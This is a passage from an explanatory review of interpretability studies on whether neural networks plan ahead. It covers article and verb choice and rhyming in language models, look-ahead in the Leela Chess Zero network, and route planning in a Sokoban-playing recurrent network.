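The single-unit explanation is harder to test this way, because removing part of the unit should also make "an" less likely. Two other results count against it. When the researchers supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time, so the noun doesn't depend entirely on its article. When they boosted the noun features in unrelated story fragments, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it.

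### Verbs, genders and measure words

Hanna and Ameisen reply to the single-unit explanation mainly with a second task. To continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. It seems much less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog left" as one word.

This task also involves arithmetic, since a model that chooses the verb by planning has to work out that 5 – 4 = 1 before it has to write the answer. A heuristic could avoid the subtraction by writing "is" whenever the first number is one more than the second. But the researchers found features for "1" that were active before the verb. Removing them made "is" less likely and boosting them made it more likely, which we would not expect if the model relied only on that heuristic. As with articles, the changes affected only the less common form.

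Smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the right verb, so they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, by contrast, tended to write "1" when the researchers supplied an incorrect "is", even though this was the wrong answer to the subtraction. Grammatical agreement evidently influenced their answers more than the arithmetic did.

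The results for Spanish were much weaker. To complete "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The marine animal with eight tentacles is"), a model has to choose the masculine article "el" before "pulpo" ("octopus"). No model chose the feminine article "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it. Removing or boosting noun features had little effect, mainly because there were few of them. Those few often represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 isn't good enough at Spanish.

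They also tried Chinese, which Qwen-3 handles better. Chinese nouns take measure words, which come before the noun, somewhat like "head" in "four head of cattle". The researchers suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and boosted those for another's. This produced the second noun's measure word in about 20% of cases in the least responsive model and 52% in the most responsive, and the effect was generally stronger in larger models. Blocking its path through later features cut the effect by about half. The test used only ten sentences, but the results suggest that this kind of planning isn't limited to English articles and verbs.

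### Does planning require a large model?

Only the larger Qwen-3 models reliably chose the less common form. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Accuracy on "an" rose steadily through the middle sizes and passed 80% at 14 billion. For "is", the 4-billion model did slightly worse than chance, and the 8-billion model was always right.

The smaller models' failures don't mean they lack the mechanism altogether. Boosting the noun features worked well in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models had far fewer active noun features when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. The smallest models rarely had any active. The 14-billion model had many even when it chose the wrong article, so something other than a missing plan must explain its remaining errors.

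Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in even the smallest of the 23 models they tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". To steer a model from "elephant" to "whale", they subtracted its average activity on questions about elephants from its average activity on questions about whales. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity at the question mark of a new question about an elephant.

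This made the models more likely to answer "whale" and shifted the article from "an" towards "a". The article changed in the expected direction in all 23 models, although the instruction-tuned ones responded more strongly to neutral questions that either noun could answer.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Maar and colleagues measured whether a strong artificial signal could change which article a model chose, while Hanna and Ameisen also measured how often models chose the right article unaided. A small model could respond to the signal but rarely produce a strong enough one itself.

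The steering evidence is also less specific, because all the training questions for "elephant" lead to "an" and all those for "whale" lead to "a". The difference between their averages may therefore contain information about the article itself, and adding it could change the article without going through the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments with individual features provide stronger evidence that the noun matters.

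### Can a plan be made of heuristics?

Hanna and Ameisen describe planning in their models as piecemeal abilities rather than a general mechanism, which a model learns sooner for tasks that are common or important for reducing its training error. The circuits often share a structure, in which features for a future word activate features that prepare for it, but the preparation differs by task. The same models that planned for articles showed little backward planning in rhyming couplets.

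Planning in this sense is therefore compatible with a bag of heuristics. A model could use one narrow rule to activate "accountant" when the text mentions financial records, and another to make "an" more likely when "accountant" is active and an article is due. Neither rule is a general procedure, but together they meet both conditions if "accountant" also causes the model to write the noun. A rule linking financial records directly to "an" would produce the same article without a plan because, unlike the second rule, it wouldn't use a representation of a word that the model hasn't written yet.

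Training may also help explain why planning is patchy. In ordinary training, a model that wrongly favors "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. Hanna and Ameisen, who take this point from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when they are trained on text they generated themselves, as in some forms of reinforcement learning.

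Hanna and Ameisen compared models before and after instruction tuning, but the results give no clear answer. The tuned versions were much better at choosing "is" but slightly worse at choosing "an". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, because tuning emphasizes mathematics more, while the task of choosing "an" looks more like ordinary text.

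## Do language models plan their rhymes or improvise them?

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end in a word that rhymes with the first line. A model could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or plan, choosing that word early and building the line toward it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it uses. They have concentrated on the line break, the last token a model reads before it starts the second line.

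### Rabbits and habits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only at the end of the line because some features favoured its sound and others its meaning.

The attribution graph showed that, at the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then helped to produce "rabbit" at the end of that line.

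To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and boosted a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They intervened on one token at a time and measured the effect on the last word, and the intervention had an effect only at the line break.

The planned word also affected the middle of the line, which is the best evidence of backward planning in any of the rhyme experiments. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", with no comparison. "Rabbit" and "habit" rhyme with "grab it" equally well, so a change in the rhyme can't explain the change in the middle words.

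Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which the model had originally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both injections overrode the rhyme with "light".

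The 70% figure counts only last words, and the words before them adapted to different degrees. In one line, the mention of a meadow leads naturally to "green", but a poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green". The injections also show only that a word represented at the line break can control the line, not how often the model puts one there by itself.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some words, or that the model may not always plan.

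### The same couplet in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes. No feature passed their suppression test for planning at any step of the line.

They also manually examined the circuit behind "habit". One group of features responded to sounds such as "et", and another to words about compulsion, such as "must" and "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when that word was due. The model seems to have combined sound and meaning at the last moment, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected of Claude.

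The comparison covers a single poem, and the method can find a plan only if the sparse autoencoders have a feature for it. Even so, a rhyme that suits its line is poor evidence of planning, since the smaller model produced one without any detectable plan.

### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their test to 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned model could solve. They could classify its behaviour on only 24, of which it planned on 13 and improvised on 11. They found no clear rule for when it would plan, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising within a single program.

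In one problem, the model had to return the largest number that a list of digits can form. It began with the variable name "digits" and then sorted the list. A feature promoting "sort" was active before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model started with "max_num" instead, never sorted the list and failed the tests.

Another of their examples is less convincing. To compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, the model wrote the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The researchers identified a feature that promoted the "2" in this formula, and suppressing it made the model write an incorrect recursive program instead. But they traced the feature to the word "find" in the instructions, which comes before the name of the problem. A transformer processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, so the feature's activity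 at "find" could not depend on which formula the problem would need. Suppressing the feature may have disrupted how the model processed the task rather than removed a plan to use the formula.

The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It also showed signs of planning, sometimes for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral problem, features for both "2" and a minus sign were active, and the model wrote an incorrect formula containing the minus sign. Suppressing the minus sign's features made it write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice among plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. This conclusion is tentative, because there were only 13 planning problems and there is some doubt about one of the main examples.

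### How Qwen-3 looks back for a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen studied rhyme on a larger scale. They generated 985 first lines on 43 topics, such as first love and wildlife, and had Qwen-3 models write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Including lines that matched only in the vowel, as "craze" and "page" do, raised the figure to about 80%.

They then traced up to 100 successful rhymes in each model. In the larger models, they found a circuit that does most of its work late in the line. One of the couplets was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid", and the 14-billion model completed it in these steps:

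1. At the end of the first line, features for the sound "-ayed" become active, along with features that mark the end of a line of verse.
2. The model writes most of the second line with little sign of planning.
3. Near the end of the second line, features that usually fire two to four tokens before a line break become active.
4. These features make attention heads look back to the end of the first line. The end-of-line features there show the heads where to look.
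5. The heads bring the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where it raises the probability of words such as "laid".
6. Once the model has written the rhyme, end-of-line features become active again and it ends the line.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the main parts of this circuit by changing the features' activity. When they boosted the end-of-line features early in the second line, the model ended the line too soon. When they suppressed the same features after the rhyme, it kept writing. Boosting the features for a nearly finished line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing those features cut the rhyme rate to below 20% on couplets that the models had previously rhymed every time.

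They also tested the look back directly. They picked the five attention heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed the nearly-over features, and blocked those heads from attending there. Rhyming dropped well below its original 100%, but by less than when they suppressed the features themselves, so other heads or other effects of the features must also contribute.

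This circuit is a good example of how rules can produce verse that looks planned. In words, the rules are roughly:

- if a line of rhyming verse is nearly over, check how the previous line ended;
- if it ended in "-ayed", favour words with that sound;
- if the rhyme is complete, end the line.

The model's ordinary preference for words that fit the sentence then selects among the rhyming words. After "Hope flickers where the shadows", words such as "fall", "dance" and "played" would fit, while "made", "afraid", "played" and "laid" would rhyme. Few words are in both groups. In the same way, a rule about the last digit and a rule about the rough size of a result can together pick out 158, although each alone leaves many candidates.

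The rhyme rules form an ordered sequence rather than an unordered bag, because the model has to look back to get the rhyme sound. But the model could follow this sequence without representing "laid" while it writes "Hope flickers". The result shows some signs of improvisation, since standard English would have "the shadows lay". A writer who chose the rhyme first might have written a sentence that suited it better, although people who plan their verse also write awkward lines.

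### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosting those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a moderate success, given that the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed only 60% of the time.

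They count this as forward planning, because changing an early representation changed a later word. But a feature for "-ayed" also records the sound of a word the model has just read. Changing it is a bit like changing the last word of the first line, which should change the rhyme in any model that can rhyme, even one that chooses its rhymes at the last moment. The words in the middle of the second line are a better test.

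Steering did change these words, and in the two larger models it altered the line more than ordinary random sampling did. The next question was whether the new words led up to the new rhyme. For example, "light" is an easy ending for a line that begins "Soaring above bathed in a golden", but not for one that begins "Soaring above where true joy will".

Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original lines and the steered lines. They then had the model complete each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets, so the steered lines' different wording didn't lead into that rhyme any better. The results for the larger models slightly favoured planning.

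Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion using a different test. They took the 23 models from their experiments on "a" and "an" and steered them between ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing". In the first step, which needs no steering, they let a model write second lines, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the same model to fill in the missing word. If a model often answers "trick" when given only "And stood for years, enduring every", it must be getting the rhyme from those words.

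All the models restored the right rhyme more often than chance. When Maar and colleagues steered the second line towards a new rhyme, the models restored it about as often as they had the original. The lines about soaring come from this experiment. Gemma2 9B, steered from "-ing" to "-ight", changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

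The two tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so even a small hint in the second line can affect the result. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue steering, so small hints matter less. The middle words could hint at the rhyme without making it much easier to reach.

Topic could also account for some of the hints. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, and the next line probably is too, so a model could end it with "light" without planning to rhyme. Steering doesn't fully remove this problem. Maar and colleagues computed the steering direction for "-ight" by averaging over lines that end in words like "light" and "night", so the direction may encode the topic as well as the sound.

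Both groups also found evidence of preparation over very short distances. In some couplets by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, a feature for a specific word became active shortly before that word. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while models continued fragments of children's stories. One model changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the best model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the boosted word, stayed coherent and had a phrase that led up to the word.

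In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read the end of the first line throughout the second line but mostly affected the output near its end. In four couplets, they replaced only these heads' outputs with those from a steered run, which reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect at the point where the line changed course. The timing resembles that of the Qwen-3 circuit and suggests that apparent planning for a whole line may often be preparation for its last few words.

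### Rhyme information at the line break

Ma and Rui looked for what they call a planning site, a token position whose activity determines the later rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

First, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second line's last word from the model's activity at the line break. That word came about eight tokens later on average. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency, but they did much better on couplets.

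To check whether the line break was special, Ma and Rui compared it with the first token after it. The line break's advantage grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the line break had a clear advantage only in the largest models tested.

They then tested whether the models used this information. They prepared five pairs of prompts. In each pair, the first lines ended in words with similar meanings but different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear", and the second lines began with the same few words. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced its activity at a single token with its activity from the other prompt. If the token's activity determines the rhyme, "She felt a sudden sense of fright, / and hoped that" should continue with something that rhymes with "fear", such as "someone would appear".

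The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activity in all layers at once:

| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The line break had a clear effect in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme in the early layers. Around layer 30, its influence fell and the line break's rose. The line break's effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of completions switched (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%).

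Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui calculated what these heads would have produced at the line break if the last word's activity alone had come from the other prompt. They then inserted just those outputs into the original run. This switched 57% of completions, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing all of the line break's activity at the best layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

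Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B both have readable rhyme information at the line break, yet changing it does almost nothing.

The result doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B plans its rhymes as Claude does. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so we don't know whether the line break also affects the words in between. The heads could be carrying a sound rather than a chosen word. If so, Gemma-3-27B might improvise much as Qwen-3 does, except that it uses information from the line break instead of the word before it. The result also comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the switching rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across them.

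Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern: steering at the last word of the first line worked in all their models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. When they stopped Gemma3 27B from attending to one of these tokens while it wrote the second line, it could still rhyme well, but it couldn't when they blocked both. The line break is therefore one source of the rhyme in this model, but not the only one.

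### A search for plans in small models

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested whether the line-break result from Claude 3.5 Haiku holds in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The first experiments used poems that stopped just before the rhyme. Boosting a feature for a different rhyming word changed the output only at or next to the last token of the prompt, never at a line break. Random directions also had their largest effect at the end of the prompt, though it was much smaller. An effect at a single position is not evidence of planning on its own, since almost any intervention has its largest effect just before the output.

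A prompt that ends just before the rhyme also leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the line break before the last line and applied steering there, so the models had to write the whole line. Three of the models wrote 8,640 lines in total, some with steering and some without.

The steering had a strong but brief effect. In one set of 720 steered lines from Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line 703 times. The rest of the line continued to its usual rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", where the injected word was "around" and the line had to rhyme with "about". In Claude, by contrast, an injected word usually appeared at the end of the line, with other words leading up to it.

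A simple count of rhymes would have hidden this difference by making steering look slightly successful, because it includes lines that start with "around" and repeat it at the end. In that set, 38 steered lines ended in the rhyme group of "around", compared with 21 of 720 lines without steering. Excluding every line that contained the injected word reduced the counts to 0 with steering and 17 without.

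These experiments depend on transcoder features, and the right features might be missing. For the last test, Jacopin therefore replaced the model's entire activity at the line break. The replacement came from a poem that was identical up to that point except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. Of 1,260 lines from Gemma 2 2B, 11 took the new rhyme, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. That difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. The activity at the line break did differ between the poems, so it carried some information about the previous word, but that information had almost no effect on the model's rhyme.

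### Size, missing features or improvisation

Jacopin offers three explanations for these results. The models may be too small to plan, the transcoders may not detect their plans, or the models may really improvise. The same explanations apply to the wider disagreement between studies.

Size matters within a model family. The line break had no effect in Gemma-3 at 12 billion parameters but a large effect at 27 billion, and both rhyming and the success of steering improved with size in Qwen-3. Architecture or training must also matter, because Llama-3.1-70B showed no effect at the line break, while the much smaller Gemma2 9B did. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on their measures of planning than base models of the same size.

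Missing features weaken several of the negative results. Claude's transcoder had 30 million features, whereas the largest that Jacopin used had 2.5 million. Jacopin also chose features by the words they promote, since there was no tool for tracing attribution graphs with these transcoders. This method tends to find features that produce a word immediately instead of features that prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen say that their automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, which may have weakened their steering.

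Replacing all the activity at a token avoids this problem, and doing so at the line break still had no effect in most models. That is good evidence against a plan stored there, but a plan could be stored elsewhere. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the activity at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme at every layer. In the later layers, this activity might include a shortlist of rhyming words as well as a sound. If so, a model could plan without using the line break.

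The best test would be to repeat the change from "rabbit" to "habit" in these models, because those words rhyme. Most experiments on open models change the rhyme sound instead, which should affect the ending whether a model plans or improvises. If changing only the candidate word also changed the middle of the line to suit it, the model must have been working towards a particular word.

The strongest evidence for improvisation is an account of how a model produces its rhymes without a plan. Qwen-3's circuit shows this in detail, and Gemma-2-2B's circuit for "habit" shows it for one poem. Failing to find a plan is weaker evidence, so Jacopin describes the planning result as "not recovered" in small models, not as refuted.

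Language models probably do both. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned at least some of its rhymes, while most of the open models seem to rely mainly on looking back at earlier words, with some preparation over the last few words. The largest of these open models has 70 billion parameters, and these findings may not hold for the much more capable models of late 2026.

### Piecemeal planning

Qwen-3 could plan when choosing between "a" and "an" but mostly not when writing couplets, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's view that models learn to plan separately for each task. If planning were one general mechanism, a model that could plan for articles should also be able to plan for couplets.

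They suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because the preparation depends on the task. To prepare for "accountant", a model has to change one article, but to prepare for "rabbit", it has to find a sentence that can end with that word. Each skill takes up some of the model's limited capacity, so training should first favour ways to reduce prediction errors that need less of it. A small model may therefore learn to choose between "a" and "an", which it needs constantly, but lack the capacity to plan couplets.

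Experiments on other models fit this view. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model answers questions. Maar and colleagues found that a different head was important for that task. Gemma-2-2B planned on some programming problems and improvised on others that looked similar.

The piecemeal view also explains why it is hard to tell from a single test whether a model plans. A larger model might learn to plan rhymes as another separate skill, or it might develop a mechanism that several tasks share. Researchers could test this by disabling the components a model uses to plan rhymes and checking whether it can still plan articles and code.

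## Do game-playing networks look ahead or match patterns?

Planning is easier to test for in games than in poems. A couplet can end in many good words, so researchers first have to guess which one a model might be planning. If a chess puzzle has only one winning line, they already know the best moves and can check whether a network represents the later ones before it makes the first. Each network in these experiments learned to play a single game and never read any text, so the results can show what neural networks are able to learn, but not what language models do.

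### Looking for the third move in Leela Chess Zero

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network can learn to look ahead or relies purely on "collections of simple heuristics". They studied Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. They removed the search program, so the network had to choose its move in one forward pass, and it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

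Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its score for a move depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that met their criteria, mainly that Leela solved them and a smaller, weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

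For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues made small random changes to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Such changes should have little effect on simple heuristics that both networks share. The researchers then replaced Leela's activity on one square, at one layer, with its activity from the changed position. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other moves.

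In the early layers, the square the researchers had changed mattered most. The landing square of the third move became important in the middle layers, and the landing square of the first move mattered most in the late layers. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from these three squares, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

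One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In the example, it would copy from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues set this single connection to zero, which lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

They also found 78 heads that attend along the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what it attacks from there. The researchers blocked the relevant heads from reading the third move's landing square, except for the connection back to the square the piece came from. In 60% of puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other types of piece had little effect.

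A simple probe could predict the third move's landing square from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Together, these experiments are strong evidence of something like backward planning, since the representation of a later move helps the network choose an earlier one. They don't show forward planning, because this version of Leela computes each move afresh from the current board alone. It may find the rook move in order to choose the knight move, but it then has to find the rook move again on the next turn.

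The comparison with a weaker network helps to exclude heuristics that both networks have, but it doesn't exclude additional heuristics that a larger network may have learned, including ones for complicated tactics.

### Further ahead and along more than one line

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Probes detected the seventh move with low accuracy, and Cruz suggests that this is close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

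The results vary greatly with the geometry of the puzzle. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just landed and the player then moves to a different square. It matters less when all three moves land on different squares. The head is also more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in the other puzzles.

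However, head 12 seems to respond to the same capture pattern whether it occurs in moves one to three or three to five. Reusing one component at different depths is more efficient than learning a separate rule for each. Cruz describes this as general pattern matching across time and acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether the network plans.

Cruz tested whether Leela considers more than one line, using 609 positions in which the network gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. The probability of each first move therefore seems to depend partly on its own continuation.

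The network can do this without comparing the two lines step by step. If one move's continuation looks worse, that move's score falls, which automatically makes the other move more probable. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They replaced its attention and MLP layers with sparse features and listed the 100 features that most affected each of the top two moves. On average, the two lists overlapped by only 7% (intersection over union). The network apparently evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel and compares their scores at the end.

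### A correct move that the network does not play

A network can find a good continuation and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Often a middle or late layer favoured the winning move, but the final output was a different move. They call these cases "forgotten puzzles".

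Using much the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could find the rest of the winning line if someone else made the first move.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, and probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer, cutting the single connection in head 12 removed the move from first place 29.9% of the time.

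The network seems to override the correct move because it favors safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve giving up material, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. In 63%, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the final MLP layer must have changed the choice. Such caution is usually sensible, since the network's rating in the researchers' tournament falls from 2268 to 1670 without the last layer.

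To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activity at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 it had solved before. Random changes had much less effect. But the altered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than remove an override. Bold moves are often correct in puzzles, so a bolder network would do better even without an override to remove.

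Leela's network learns to predict which moves a search program will explore most. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training objective did not cause the network's mistakes. The network had probably never seen these positions, and it applied a preference that works in most others.

Lin and colleagues found a similar case in the newer network. White could checkmate by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. When they removed a feature that detected White's own pawn on g2, the checkmating move's probability rose to 90.6%. They attribute the low initial probability to the network giving too much weight to defence, though this is a single position.

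Sandmann and colleagues place their finding between two lines of research. Studies of look-ahead in chess and planning in Sokoban found algorithms that affect a network's output, while Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with heuristics. In the forgotten puzzles, an algorithm and heuristics are both active, but the heuristics determine the network's output. In a partial parallel from arithmetic, Sun and colleagues found that probes can often read the correct sum from Gemma 2 2B's activations when the model writes a wrong one.

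Sandmann and colleagues have not identified the neurons behind the preference for safety. That preference could itself be a bag of heuristics, made up of many small rules about exposed kings and undefended pieces, but nobody has shown this.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The best route may take dozens of steps, many more than the few moves researchers have traced in chess networks.

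The main network in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It learned through reinforcement learning, without an explicit model of how the game works. It runs its three layers three times before each step. Unlike Leela, it keeps an internal state from one step to the next, so it can store a plan and improve it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and used them to choose its actions. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When drawn on the board as arrows, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

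These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

To test whether the plans controlled its behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's signal for "never" to squares on that route, and a signal pointing towards the long route at its start. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with adding random signals of similar strength:

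| Layer changed | Player's route | Random signal | Box's route | Random signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The levels were simple and made for the experiment. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on a standard set of hard levels. Their probe predicted the directions of box pushes about 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the plan at a box's square produced the intended push 49.3% of the time on average. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Changes that would trap a box often failed, and when the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually returned to a better plan.

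The same study found that the network sometimes walks in circles before a push. Its plan changes 60% faster while it circles than at other times, so it seems to have learned to circle to get more time for planning.

### Is the Sokoban mechanism a search?

A network can have a plan without having searched for it. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. They couldn't find a representation of each plan's value, and extra time helped on different levels from those where a standard search program has to examine more positions. But Bush and colleagues thought the process closely resembled a search from both ends at once, though they based this on examples of how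 the plans grew.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, settled much of this by examining the network's weights. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number per square. In many of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means the player or a box will later move from there in a particular direction. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

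The network builds a route in these channels as follows:

1. It marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Small sets of weights, called plan extension kernels, extend each route by a square or so at a time. Some extend it in a straight line and others make it turn.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same kernels spread back along a blocked route until it disappears.
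4. If two directions compete on one square, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

This is search in a loose sense, because the network develops alternative routes, discards blocked ones and selects one. It doesn't clearly meet the stricter definition, because a route's strength is only partly like an estimate of its value and doesn't, for example, reflect the route's length. The network prefers short routes mainly because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers could use this to make the network take a longer route.

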